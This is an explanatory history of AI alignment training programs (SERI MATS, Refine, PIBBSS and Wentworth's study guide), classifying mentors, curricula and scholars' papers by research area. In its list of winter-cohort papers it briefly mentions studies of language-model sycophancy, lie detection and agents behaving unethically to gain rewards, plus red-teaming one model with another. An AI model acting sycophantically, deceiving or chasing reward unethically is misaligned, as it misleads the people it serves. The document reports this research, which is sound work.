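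MATS counts seven mentors for that summer. The seventh may have been William Saunders of OpenAI, who appears in neither of that year's announcements. According to MATS's profile *Dane Sherburn*, Saunders mentored Sherburn that autumn on getting language models to criticize step-by-step reasoning about arithmetic.

The winter cohort was much larger. Kidd, Warlop and Smith (2022) announced 17 mentors in *SERI MATS Program*. The training phase ran from 7 November to mid-December, at 10 to 20 hours a week. Selected scholars then did full-time research in Berkeley from 3 January to 24 February 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund offered $6,000 for the training phase and $16,000 for the research.

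The announcement listed the mentors without their research agendas, so the labels below describe the work each mentor was known for in 2022. Labels based on later papers would be misleading. For example, Alex Turner's scholars later published research on steering language models, but in 2022 he was known for theorems about power-seeking and for shard theory, an account of how reinforcement learning might shape a system's values.

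| Main subject | Mentors announced for winter 2022–23 |
|---|---|
| Agent foundations (4) | John Wentworth; Vanessa Kosoy, on a mathematical theory of learning agents; Nate Soares of MIRI; Vivek Hebbar, on goal-directed reasoning |
| Conceptual arguments about trained systems (7) | Evan Hubinger; Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, on shard theory; Richard Ngo; Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, on how systems come to pursue the wrong goal; Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman of Aligned AI |
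| Cooperation and conflict between AI systems (2) | Andrew Critch; Jesse Clifton |
| Interpretability (1) | Neel Nanda |
| Training and evaluation of current systems (3) | Beth Barnes; Owain Evans, on truthfulness in language models; Dan Hendrycks |

Hebbar's label is the least certain of the four in the top row. He had been a MATS scholar, and some of his earlier work was about the mathematics of trained networks.

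Agent foundations' share of MATS mentors rose between the program's two 2022 cohorts, from one in six (17%) in the summer to four in 17 (24%) in the winter. Ngo's introductory course, by contrast, moved towards less theory.

Three of the six summer mentors (Barnes, Gao and Gray) worked mainly on language models, compared with two of the 17 winter mentors (Barnes and Evans). Including Nanda and Hendrycks, who worked on language models as well as other networks, brings the winter count to four. Six summer mentors are too few to show a trend. Much of the winter line-up stayed close to current machine learning, even though few of its mentors focused on language models.

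### Borderline mentors

Hubinger worked at MIRI, and his research in 2022 was almost entirely theoretical. But it was about what training does to neural networks, so it counts as conceptual argument, like "Risks from Learned Optimisation".

Armstrong had spent years on MIRI-style problems such as corrigibility and inferring preferences from irrational behaviour, so there is a case for placing him in the top row. By 2022 his company was working on a problem closer to machine learning. If two features always occur together in the training data, a classifier could have learned either one, and Armstrong wanted systems to notice such ambiguities and handle them safely. Gorman worked on the same problem, so it would be inconsistent to move him without considering her too.

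Critch wrote the paper on cooperation between programs that read each other's source code, which is agent foundations by any definition. In 2022 he was writing about "boundaries", which separate an agent from its surroundings and which other agents might respect. But he was also concerned with interactions among many AI systems and institutions, an interest close to that of Clifton, who studied how AI systems could avoid damaging conflicts. BlueDot Impact's optional week on agent foundations in 2023 included a research agenda on this subject, so Clifton could arguably count as an agent foundations mentor too.

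These decisions make a large difference:

| Who counts as agent foundations | Summer 2022 | Winter 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the clearer cases | 1 of 6 (17%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Also Hubinger, Armstrong and Critch | 3 of 6 (50%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Also Gorman and Clifton | 3 of 6 (50%) | 9 of 17 (53%) |

In the middle row, the change between the cohorts goes in the opposite direction, because Hubinger and Armstrong count for more in a list of six. With such small numbers, it's safer to say that agent foundations had a substantial minority of mentors in both cohorts, and that theory in the organizers' broad sense had at least half.

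### What three of the streams asked for

In episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022), recorded before the summer cohort began, Wentworth explained his plan to understand agency through natural abstractions. He used bacteria and financial markets as examples of agents, and discussed selection theorems, which aim to show what kinds of agent a process such as evolution or training tends to produce. *MATS Models* (Wentworth, 2022) describes the teams of three he wanted for his stream: a theorist, an experimentalist, and a "distillitator", who draws out the theorist's half-formed ideas and writes them up clearly. He found experimentalists easiest to recruit, because machine-learning experience shows on a résumé, and good writing samples helped him judge distillitators. Theorists were the hardest to recognize, especially if they explained things badly.

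A participant named Rohan recorded Wentworth's winter training phase day by day in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. The group met online four days a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour. In one exercise, scholars imagined a computer that finishes any program within microseconds and were asked to write programs for it, such as one that detects any optimizer inside a neural network, along with the optimizer's goal. Because more computing power would not help, scholars who still can't write such a program have found a conceptual obstacle. In another exercise, they read Critch's post on boundaries and had about ten minutes to define a boundary mathematically. They then looked for mistakes in one of the definitions and asked what would go wrong if an AI system relied on it.

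Only one of the six weeks was about experiments. Before it began, each scholar trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, then examined how sensitive its performance was to changes in the weights. Near a trained network with weights w, a small change d raises the loss by roughly

½ dᵀHd

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its eigenvalues measure how steeply the loss rises in different directions. A step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in a direction with eigenvalue 100, but by only 0.00005 in a direction with eigenvalue 0.01. The weights can therefore move a long way in flat directions while the network behaves almost the same, and Hebbar had written posts about what this flatness reveals about the information a network discards. Rohan and several others found the exercise very difficult. Rohan concluded that he preferred theory and writing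 to experiments, at least at that stage.

Applicants to Kosoy's stream needed much more mathematics. Her learning-theoretic agenda, which includes infra-Bayesianism, aims at a mathematical theory of agents that are approximately rational and have limited computing power. MATS's *Agent Foundations* lists her requirements for the winter of 2023–24, when she was mentoring on the same agenda as a year earlier. Ideal candidates had proved difficult original theorems, could turn a vague idea into a rigorous problem, and knew the theory of computation, probability theory, general topology and functional analysis. Applicants also had to solve a set of mathematical problems, and one of them wrote afterwards that they had found no method for the second question. Neither the list nor her description of the agenda mentions programming or experience with neural networks, so a mathematician who had never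 trained a network could have been an excellent candidate, and completing MLAB would have given an applicant no particular advantage.

In an interview with AXRP (2023), Nanda compared his field, mechanistic interpretability, to reverse-engineering a program, as Olah had done. He asked applicants for a later round of his stream to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up (*Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, 2025). About 32 people would then do five weeks of paid online work, and about eight of them would continue to the research phase. This test suits interpretability because a beginner can get a result from a small network within a few days. It would be much less informative for Kosoy's agenda, since even a very good mathematician may have nothing to show after 12 hours on an open problem.

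The difference between these streams is not simply that Kosoy's scholars used mathematics and Nanda's ran code. One of the two papers that MATS highlights from its summer 2022 cohort, "A Toy Model of Universality" by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda, depends on representation theory, a branch of abstract algebra. The researchers trained small networks to combine two elements of a group. Addition on a clock face is a simple case, where 9 + 5 = 2. A network can solve it by treating each number as a rotation and giving every candidate answer c a score of

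cos(2π(a + b − c)/12)

With a = 9 and b = 5, the score is 1 for c = 2 and lower for any other hour. Chughtai and his co-authors worked out the general version of this method and found it in the networks they trained. The networks shared the same overall method but differed in which rotations they used and the order in which they learned them. The work is highly mathematical, but it is interpretability because it explains what certain trained networks do. Kosoy's agenda concerns how a rational agent could learn and act, whether or not anyone has built one.

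### Scholars and published work

The list of mentors does not show how many scholars each one had. Wentworth, the only mentor clearly in agent foundations, mentions that about 15 people took part in one exercise during the summer of 2022. If they were all in his stream, he had about half of the 31 scholars. Some may have come from other streams, so this is an upper estimate, but agent foundations almost certainly had more than the sixth of the cohort that a count of mentors would suggest.

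Nanda's stream also grew unusually large. The Inside View's interview *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* covers how he mentored nine people at once through MATS. Mentors averaged between three and four scholars each in the winter of 2022–23 and four the following summer. Nine scholars would have been about 15% of either cohort.

Soares also had at least one scholar in the winter, Thomas Larsen, who had worked under Wentworth in the summer, according to a profile reproduced on Longterm Wiki. Before MATS, Larsen had been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism because he liked mathematics. He had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered, and he credited the program with giving him one.

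Published papers make the winter cohort look far more focused on language models than its mentors do. MATS highlights eight papers from it, and six are mainly about language models or agents built on them:

- two on steering a model by changing its internal activity while it runs;
- one on detecting lies by asking a model unrelated questions;
- one on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user;
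- one on how models represent features in their neurons;
- a benchmark of 134 text-based adventure games that tests whether agents behave unethically to get rewards.

A seventh paper is about a network that solves mazes. The only mainly theoretical paper is about predictions that affect what they predict. A forecaster whose penalty is the squared error normally does best by reporting their true belief. But suppose a report of p makes an event happen with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. If the forecaster reports 50%, the event has a 50% chance and the expected penalty is 0.25. If they report 100%, the chance rises to 90% and the expected penalty falls to 0.1, so they do better with a report they don't believe. Caspar Oesterheld and his co-authors prove bounds on how inaccurate such reports can be. They also show that, for events with two outcomes, other scoring rules can bring the best report as close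 as desired to an honest one if the forecaster's influence is limited.

The selection is biased towards academic papers, which experimental work produces more often than agent foundations does. Kosoy's scholars from that winter also produced work. She later linked to three examples, said that the most impressive result was still unpublished, and reported that one scholar had taken a long-term position working on her agenda. Forum posts that link to the winter announcement include a summary and a critique of one of her alignment proposals, both from November 2022, and a post on the old puzzle of getting an AI to make diamonds.

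The other bias comes from timing, because several of the eight papers appeared well into 2023. By then ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made language models an obvious subject, and some of the scholars had changed direction. The papers are better evidence of what the scholars ended up working on than of what MATS offered them in October 2022.

### The argument for many agendas

In the spring of 2022, the organizers described alignment as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that the field had not settled on its central problems or methods. They chose a mixed line-up to support many agendas, so that the failure of one would not mean the failure of the others. They also wanted to train people who could eventually pursue their own agendas and mentor others. In 2023, Rocket and colleagues still described a "portfolio approach", and added that unusual agendas are worth exploring because they may help the field find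 a new paradigm.

The argument depends on the agendas being different enough to fail separately. If a program backs ten agendas, each with an independent 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But suppose all ten depend on the same assumption, such as that methods tested on today's networks will carry over to much more capable ones. If this assumption has a 20% chance of being true, and each agenda independently has a 50% chance of success if it is true and no chance otherwise, then each agenda still has a 10% chance overall, but the probability that at least one succeeds is just under 20%.

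In this second program, replacing one of the ten agendas with an unrelated one raises the total chance of success to about 24%, even if the new agenda has only a 5% chance of succeeding. Organizers of a program that is mostly deep-learning research therefore have a good reason to include some agent foundations, even if they think each theoretical agenda is less likely to work. The same reasoning would support adding deep learning to a program made up mostly of theorists.

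The argument does not settle how many theory mentors there should be, because the numbers in such a calculation are guesses and an agenda with one or two scholars may never get far enough to succeed. The calculation also treats the agendas as independent, although a good idea in one may help another. To encourage such exchange, the organizers tried to mix scholars from different streams in shared housing and Alignment 201 discussion groups.

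When choosing mentors for the summer of 2023, the organizers considered variety, but also how much each agenda might reduce catastrophic risk, how experienced the mentor was, and what the mentor would do without the program's support. Money was short, and they assigned places one at a time, wherever they thought another scholar would be most valuable. An experienced mentor might receive four scholars before a newer mentor received one, though a new mentor's first scholar could take priority over an experienced mentor's eighth. This way, a line-up could include many agendas while most scholars worked on a few of them.

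### Summer 2023 and later cohorts

The fifteen mentors announced for the summer of 2023 included neither Kosoy nor Soares. Wentworth and Hebbar remained, so agent foundations had two of the 15 mentors, or 13%, compared with 24% in the winter. Armstrong, Gorman and Critch were also absent. If the borderline mentors Hubinger and Clifton are included, the summer share is 27%, still about half the winter figure counted the same way.

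Most of the newcomers worked on current systems, with the exception of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at OpenAI. Ethan Perez had led research on using one language model to red-team another, and Ngo's late 2022 course assigned that work. Lee Sharkey worked on interpretability, and Jeffrey Ladish worked on AI and hacking. Janus (a pseudonym) and Nicholas Kees Dupuis studied language models and how researchers could use them. Counting Evans, at least four of the 15 mentors worked mainly on language models, and the program's list of agendas included "Aligning language models" and "Powerseeking in language models".

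The line-up changed again before the program started. Rocket and colleagues list Claudia Shi among the final mentors but not Kokotajlo. They also count Sharkey as returning from the winter cohort, although that cohort's announcement didn't list him. About a third of the final summer projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of AI behaviour, and a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. Only two of the 15 mentors, Nanda and Sharkey, specialized in interpretability, so the share of projects in that field was again larger than the share of mentors.

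Kosoy did join the winter 2023–24 cohort, but too late to be included in the original announcement, *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*. Wentworth was also missing from it, so the initial list had no clear agent foundations mentor. The closest was David Dalrymple, who favoured mathematical guarantees of safety. In a comment on the retrospective, one of the organizers later called the winter cohort "our most empirical research dominated cohort".

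MATS still includes agent foundations, though the program has grown much larger. MATS reports that its summer 2026 cohort had 120 participants and 100 mentors. Theory is now one of seven tracks, alongside empirical research, forecasting, policy, security, biosecurity and founding new organizations. In MATS's *Stream overview* for the winter 2026 cohort, two of the first 19 track labels are "Theory", or about one in ten. This is only a rough estimate for the whole program, since the full list is longer and streams differ in size.

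Agent foundations made up less than a tenth of the total. Two of the theoretical streams from summer 2026 illustrate why. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, ran one on when people can justifiably trust AI systems, and looked for applicants with both philosophical and mathematical skill. The Alignment Research Center ran another for people with a strong mathematical background, but it aimed to explain the behaviour of neural networks. On the empirical side, researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pooled their projects in a single "megastream" on the safety of large language models.

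## Programs built around conceptual research: Refine, PIBBSS and Wentworth's study guide

A newcomer who did not want to start from language models could apply to one of the theory mentors at SERI MATS, but would then work on someone else's agenda. Refine, a three-month incubator, was for people who wanted to create their own. The PIBBSS fellowship brought researchers from other sciences and philosophy to work with alignment mentors. Neither Refine nor PIBBSS expected applicants to know machine learning. In 2021, John Wentworth, who later became a MATS mentor, published a long list of subjects to learn for people studying alone.

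### Conceptual research and agent foundations

Conceptual alignment research relies mainly on argument and definition instead of experiment. Examples include the Alignment Research Center's thought experiment about the diamond in the vault and the debate about whether trained networks would have goals. Much of this work needs little mathematics, and a good deal of it is about neural networks without requiring anyone to train one.

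Agent foundations is one part of conceptual research. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair, who has worked on the subject independently since 2022, describes its aim as stating mathematically what it means to be an agent. He compares this to Newton's account of motion and to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure a person could follow step by step.

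Altair also notes that people in the field want such a theory to answer different questions: what an ideal agent should do, which systems count as agents, or how to design agents that are safe or limited. MIRI's work on decision theory and logical uncertainty mostly addresses the first question, and Altair's own work the second. He starts from optimization, in which something steers a system's state into a small region of the possible states. A ball on a hillside also ends up in a small region, at the bottom, from many starting points. A good definition of optimization has to explain how the ball differs from a chess program, or why both count as optimizers to some degree.

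He calls decision theory and game theory core topics but leaves them out of his agenda, partly because MIRI has already covered them comparatively well. A student can therefore prepare for agent foundations without much decision theory. Altair expects even incremental results to take years, so a three-month program is unlikely to produce any.

### Refine

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, ran Refine from August to October 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. Adam Shimi, who led the company's epistemology team, designed the program and was its mentor. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), he argues that no current approach looks like a full solution, so more people need to work on the problem from different angles.

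He did not expect existing programs to supply them. Participants in SERI MATS learned the field from an established researcher, and he thought they also absorbed that researcher's assumptions about what the problem is, and that AGI Safety Fundamentals strongly reflected Ngo's. He also rejected some common beliefs about what a conceptual researcher needs, such as mastery of mathematics and philosophy, a background in machine learning, and knowledge of all the previous literature.

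Refine had five participants, four from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already had a deep involvement with alignment research, two had thought about the problem a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Before the start, they were to read and discuss five posts:

- Andrew Critch on disasters that involve many AI systems and institutions instead of a single powerful system;
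- Wentworth's "Why Agent Foundations? An Overly Abstract Explanation";
- Evan Hubinger on how anyone could become confident that a machine-learning system is safe;
- Paul Christiano on his research methodology;
- Nate Soares on the "sharp left turn", the possibility that a system's abilities will carry over to new situations while its alignment does not.

One of the five, Wentworth's post, is about agent foundations. That is a larger share than in any version of Ngo's introductory course, but the post argues for the subject and does not teach its results. The other four are conceptual arguments, mostly about advanced AI systems or how to study them. None is mainly about language models.

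The first two weeks covered the history and philosophy of science, then the "epistemology of alignment", or how researchers could come to know anything about systems that do not exist yet. One topic was productive mistakes, meaning approaches that fail as solutions but reveal something about the problem. For this, Shimi drew on the history of chemistry, including work on electrolysis and early theories of atoms. Participants were studying how to research a poorly understood problem, using alignment as the example, so this part of the program was neither agent foundations nor prosaic alignment.

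Participants spent the remaining ten weeks producing ideas. A participant proposed an idea, then discussed with Shimi its assumptions, limits and whatever was interesting about it. The participant followed any new directions that came out of the discussion. If there were none, they wrote up what they had learned and started on another idea.

Participants published about 25 posts, some of them on set "blog post days". According to LessWrong's *Refine* page, the second was on 20 August 2022, so participants were publishing within the first month. The titles on the Alignment Forum's *Refine* page range widely. Paul Bricman wrote about benchmarks for alignment proposals and about tying an AI system's internal representations to human ones. Another participant asked what would follow from treating AI safety as an ordinary engineering safety problem. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel contributed "All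 the posts I will never write". Participants therefore still wrote about machine learning, even though they had not started from it.

Shimi wanted Refine to produce researchers with their own, radically different agendas. He scores the result as "0/5" in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. A third was still developing an idea, a fourth had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, and the fifth wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly. All five said they would highly recommend the program and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Established researchers also told Shimi that the participants had a deep understanding of the problem by the end.

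He blamed the program's design more than the participants. He had advertised on effective altruist and rationalist websites and chat servers, so the applicants were similar in many ways and were unlikely to include a linguist or a sociologist. He had also not selected strongly enough for people who could tolerate the strain of independent research. He thought the program should have begun with a quick tour of existing work and more practice in finding flaws in arguments about alignment.

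Zero successes among five participants is weak evidence about how often such a program could succeed. If each participant had an independent 10% chance of founding a radically new agenda, all five would fail about 59% of the time. Even with a 30% chance each, all five would fail about 17% of the time. Shimi also made his assessment only weeks after the program ended.

The result is also a poor test of his argument about mentors, because Refine did not remove a mentor's influence. Much of the initial teaching consisted of Shimi's own ideas. He planned to limit his influence by acting as a generalist who could see value in almost any approach, but participants still had to defend their ideas in repeated discussions with him. A fairer test would have needed several mentors who disagreed, and more than five participants.

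By November 2022 Shimi had come to doubt the goal itself, because training people to find new directions leaves the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation. He thought he had a plan for working on that question directly, and that SERI MATS was doing well at increasing the number of conceptual researchers. Conjecture planned no second cohort, and none appears to have followed. By the end of 2024 the company was promoting a roadmap for what it calls "cognitive software". A newer program, AFFINE, shares some of Refine's purpose. Its first seminar was an intensive retreat where participants taught each other and looked for new ways to frame the deepest difficulties of alignment.

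### PIBBSS

PIBBSS stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. Its organizers reasoned that researchers in other disciplines already know a lot about intelligent behaviour in animals, brains, markets and institutions, and that some of this knowledge should apply to AI. PIBBSS's *What can we learn from biological and social systems* invited people from fields including ecology, linguistics, legal theory and statistical mechanics. The program's partners included the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which was also behind SERI MATS. The Long-Term Future Fund again provided money.

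The first PIBBSS fellowship ran for twelve weeks in the summer of 2022. The organizers chose 20 fellows from 121 applicants, matched them with 14 mentors and paid them $3,000 a month. In their retrospective, they counted about five fellows in philosophy, four in physics and complex systems, four in neuroscience and cognitive science, three in biology, two in economics, and one each in chemistry and computational social science. They had hoped for more people from legal theory, political theory and similar fields, so, like Shimi, they had some trouble reaching people far from the usual audience.

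Sixteen of the 20 fellows had not encountered technical discussions of AI risk before, so they took part in a six-week introductory reading group before the fellowship. The organizers were still revising the reading list when they wrote the retrospective, so there is no final list to classify. The first retreat, near Oxford, gives some idea of what they taught. It had sessions on instrumental convergence and on how to reason about future systems, introductory lectures on information theory and reinforcement learning theory, and a talk on the natural abstractions hypothesis.

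The projects are easier to count. The organizers sorted them by the part of alignment research they were meant to help:

| Target of the project | Fellows (approximate) | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 5 | 4 |
| Alignment of complex systems | 4 | 3 |
| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | 2 | 2 |
| Foundations of prosaic alignment | 5 | 5 |
| Ethics of machine learning | 2 | 2 |
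| Experimental and applied prosaic alignment | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 20 | 18 |

Four of the 18 projects (22%) were in agent foundations. Those four and the projects on complex systems and on minds, nine in all, were about intelligent systems in general. The other nine were about machine learning, and seven of those were about aligning trained systems. Only the two in the last row clearly involved machine-learning experiments. The organizers did not describe the projects individually, so it is unclear how many were related to language models.

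The agent foundations projects were also broader than MIRI's program. The organizers describe them as interdisciplinary work to clarify concepts of agency, optimization and cognition. A project that drew on physics and one that drew on the philosophy of action could both count as agent foundations, and neither would have needed the proofs about self-reference that run through MIRI's papers.

The organizers judged that the nine general projects made valuable progress most consistently, with roughly half gaining real momentum. Projects on the foundations of prosaic alignment had the most trouble, and mentors were less excited about them afterwards than about the others. The ones that succeeded tended to have fellows who already knew some machine learning. A plausible reason is that researchers in cognitive science and complex systems already ask what makes behaviour goal-directed, so they can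 continue with familiar concepts, while an evolutionary biologist who wants to explain something about training first has to work out how closely it matches natural selection. Natural selection acts on a varied population of organisms, but ordinary training repeatedly adjusts the weights of one network, so an idea that depends on competition within the population may not apply.

This reverses the usual worry that theory is less tractable for beginners. But "momentum" after twelve weeks is an easier standard for a conceptual project to meet than for one that must eventually explain an actual network, and the organizers acknowledged that the general projects would help alignment only indirectly.

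The organizers thought six to ten fellows had made interesting research progress. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey found the fellowship at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. Little of the research was public by then. The organizers suspected that academic habits had led fellows to hold results back for papers instead of posting them on forums, although some projects were unfinished.

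In response, they planned to teach more machine learning, including interpretability. The fellowship has continued every year, with 18 fellows and 11 mentors in 2023, according to PIBBSS's *Retrospective* for that year. Wentworth and Abram Demski have been mentors, according to PIBBSS's call for 2024 applications. But PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on the 2024 round reports more work on present-day machine learning than in 2023.

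The organization is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but its fellowship is still called PIBBSS. PrincInt has also advertised postdoctoral positions on the mathematics of interpretability. The fellowship took place in London in the summer of 2026, and a first winter cohort of about 20 is planned in Cape Town from November. It still recruits from philosophy, ecology and the humanities as well as from mathematics.

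### How the two compared with the large courses

Refine and PIBBSS together had 25 participants in 2022. The first MLAB had 28, ML Safety Scholars admitted just over 100, and a single round of AGI Safety Fundamentals in the summer of 2021 had 168. Conceptual programs were a very small part of the training available, measured by number of participants.

Refine and PIBBSS plausibly took up more participant time in total than the summer 2021 course, though the course had more participants. At 40 hours a week for twelve weeks, the two programs' 25 participants would have spent 12,000 hours. That estimate is probably too high, because some PIBBSS fellows had competing academic commitments. Participants in the course reported spending about 4.8 hours a week on it, so all 168 would have spent at most about 5,600 hours over seven weeks.

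The difference is larger for agent foundations alone. Five PIBBSS fellows working on it full-time would have spent about 2,400 hours. If all 168 participants in the Cambridge course had read about it for an hour, which is more than Ngo's lists ever assigned, they would have spent 168 hours. The course was far better at making people aware of the subject, but someone who wanted to contribute to it needed a place in a small program or a lot of time to study alone.

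### Wentworth's study guide

*Study Guide* (Wentworth, 2021) is for students who want to work on technical problems that nobody yet understands, especially agency and alignment. Wentworth says it largely reflects his own path into the field, and that it suits people who want to do his kind of research. The main list has 25 headings:

| Part of the guide | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Technical foundations | high-school basics; programming; data structures; linear algebra; mechanics and differential equations; multivariate calculus; convex optimization; Bayesian probability; microeconomics; proofs |
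| Agency and alignment "major" | introductory AI; causality; E. T. Jaynes's book on probability; information theory; *Gödel, Escher, Bach*; machine learning; algorithms; numerical algorithms; biology; economics; game theory; control theory; dynamical systems; statistical mechanics; the *Sequences*, a long series of essays on LessWrong |

A further list covers subjects that Wentworth found useful in general but less so for alignment, from electronics to fluid mechanics.

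He recommends such a wide range mainly because a problem remains mysterious when the tools of its own field have failed, so the missing idea probably comes from another field. He favors breadth over depth because students learn what kinds of questions a subject can answer when they first study it, and can easily look up details later. He also suggests keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them. If students cannot see how to model some system, even in principle, he advises them to study whichever field has good tools for it.

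Biology and economics are on the list because they offer examples of agents that already exist. Wentworth thinks a successful theory of agency will very likely involve structures like markets, and he sets an exercise in which N economists, each with some goods and their own preferences, trade until nobody wants to trade further. Suppose there are two of them, one with 8 apples and the other with 4 pears, and each values a apples and p pears at

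log a + log p

With these preferences, each economist spends half their wealth on each fruit. If an apple costs 1 and a pear costs q, the first economist buys 4 apples and the second, whose pears are worth 4q, buys 2q apples. There are 8 apples, so q must be 2, and each ends up with 4 apples and 2 pears. Wentworth is interested in more than forecasting economies, which is not his main aim, and in a reply to a commenter he suggests applying such models to a single person whose mind has several parts with different preferences.

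Machine learning is one of the 25 headings in *Study Guide*, or two if introductory AI is counted, which is close to its share in MIRI's old guide. But MIRI's guide also had separate headings for set theory, first-order logic, provability logic and decision theory, and *Study Guide* has none of these. When a commenter recommended a serious course on Gödel's theorems, Wentworth replied that the core concepts were important but that proving everything carefully was tedious and not worth much. He also advised skipping the standard introductory courses in analysis, abstract algebra and topology. His list prepares students better for asking which systems in the world are agents and how to describe them than for proving theorems about an ideal agent that reasons about itself.

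Wentworth warns against machine learning courses that teach students to call ready-made functions. He recommends building as much as possible from scratch, including working out by hand the gradients that software now computes automatically. A few weeks later, MLAB participants spent their first week, about 40 hours, doing much the same with help from a partner and teaching assistants. If each heading in Wentworth's list took 100 hours, which is modest for a university subject, the whole list would take more than a year of full-time study, and an MLAB week would be less than 2% of it.

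Wentworth does not expect anyone to finish the list. He calls it "a sum, not a logical-and", meaning that each subject adds something even if the student never reaches the others. One commenter still thought it was far too long, and advised newcomers to find mentors who could tell them what they in particular needed to learn. Another argued for taking one or two subjects to an extreme, because the most useful changes in perspective come only after the basics. The first objection is more serious for most beginners. Someone who studies alone for a year may learn a lot of mathematics without finding out whether they can make progress on alignment, although Wentworth's advice to test each tool on a real problem would reduce that risk.

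Udell's *Math Upskilling Notes* (May 2022) drew on both guides for a series of notes on textbooks, beginning with set theory and linear algebra. *A few thoughts on my self study for alignment research* describes picking whichever topics in the two lists sounded interesting.

The guide never became a course, but it stayed in use longer than Refine did. About four years after Wentworth published it, one reader returned to the comments and realized that the list matched what they had studied. They had found the mathematics very useful for modelling the world, but didn't yet know whether it would help improve the world.

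## Why organizers weighted their programs this way, and who objected

Organizers published reasons for some of their choices. The organizers of ML Safety Scholars reasoned that much AI safety research deals with existing machine-learning systems, and Shlegeris reasoned that such research takes the same skills as machine learning in general. At ARENA, McDougall and O'Rourke cited the quick feedback from experiments. Ngo told participants that agent foundations had less connection to existing systems than other approaches, but he does not appear to have explained why he cut its reading time. No organizer appears to have attributed a change in curriculum to a particular language model or to events at MIRI. Explanations based on either are inferences, and the best way to test them is to check whether the dates fit.

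### GPT-3 and InstructGPT

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | OpenAI releases GPT-3 |
| January 2021 | The AGI Safety Fundamentals pilot begins, with a list that is mostly about deep learning but has no core reading on language models |
| October 2021 | Ngo adds two readings on language models and a second one on agent foundations |
| January 2022 | OpenAI publishes InstructGPT; the first MLAB spends about half its time on language models |
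| October 2022 | Alignment 201 offers agent foundations as an elective; MATS announces a line-up with more theory mentors than in the summer |
| Late 2022 | InstructGPT is in the introductory core, and agent foundations is in the last week of reading |

InstructGPT came out too late to explain MLAB's curriculum, since the organizers had already planned a week on building transformers and another on training them. GPT-3 may well have influenced that plan. InstructGPT entered Ngo's core reading list within a year as a new example of RLHF, which the course had taught from the start. Adding it changed which systems participants read about more than it changed the balance between theory and machine learning.

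The timing of GPT-3's release doesn't fit well with agent foundations' share of Ngo's list, which peaked more than a year later. Ngo chose the first version's readings after the release, so GPT-3 could have strengthened his confidence in deep learning, but if it had changed his mind, he would probably have assigned something about it.

Some researchers did say that results had changed their minds. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano wrote that five years of progress in language modelling had provided significant evidence on the disputed question of whether training AI to imitate human thought could still compete economically with other methods by the time AI transforms the world. He put the chance at about 50-50.

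Stuart Armstrong, who had spent years on theory and was a MATS mentor in 2022, went further. Soares's *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) includes an email in which Armstrong explained why his company was running experiments. He and his colleagues had concluded that the key insights on extending an AI system's goals to new situations would not come from high-level philosophy, mathematics or modelling. They thought these approaches had been useful but had, perhaps temporarily, "run their course".

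Armstrong's experiments tested ambiguous features in image classifiers. In the labelled training images, a face's expression always matched a word written on the picture. The unlabelled images included cases such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it, and Armstrong wanted the algorithm to ask a person which feature mattered. He had moved from theory to deep learning, but not to language models, and he seems to have done so more because of his experience with the limits of theory than because of any new model.

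### MIRI's stalled research

MIRI was the main home of agent foundations, so a loss of confidence there could have spread to people designing courses. In December 2020, a month before Ngo's pilot, MIRI announced that it was pulling back from its largest effort since 2017, undisclosed research on new foundations for AI. Its leaders had hoped to find a practical way to build systems that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares writes that this project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Part of the problem was that the work was slow, and they thought AGI might arrive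 before it produced results.

In late 2020, MIRI was scaling back the "new research directions" it had begun in 2017, but it continued its older agent foundations work on embedded agency. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reports less concrete progress than expected on the newer project and a search for other approaches. MIRI considered two pieces of theory its most interesting public work of the year: infra-Bayesianism, which Ngo later assigned in Alignment 201, and Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames. Garrabrant's framework derives the boundary between agent and environment from how someone chooses to divide up a situation, whereas the usual model of an agent assumes a lasting boundary with fixed channels for observations and actions.

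MIRI was not short of money either. It had received about $6.4 million that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and decided it did not need a winter fundraiser. It expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 and $6 million to $7.5 million in 2021.

The programs did not obviously follow MIRI's retreat. Ngo's list had more agent foundations ten months after the announcement than before it, and Soares himself was a MATS mentor in the winter of 2022–23. MIRI also did not recommend prosaic alignment instead. Its research leaders remained pessimistic about most other proposals and expected their own next projects to differ from the work popular elsewhere.

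MIRI's secrecy may have influenced organizers more than its loss of confidence did. MIRI kept most of its research private by default, so courses could not assign it, and warned that its public work did not represent the whole. By 2021 a beginner could read a survey of open problems and several difficult technical papers, with little in between, while OpenAI and other laboratories were publishing short blog posts about their experiments.

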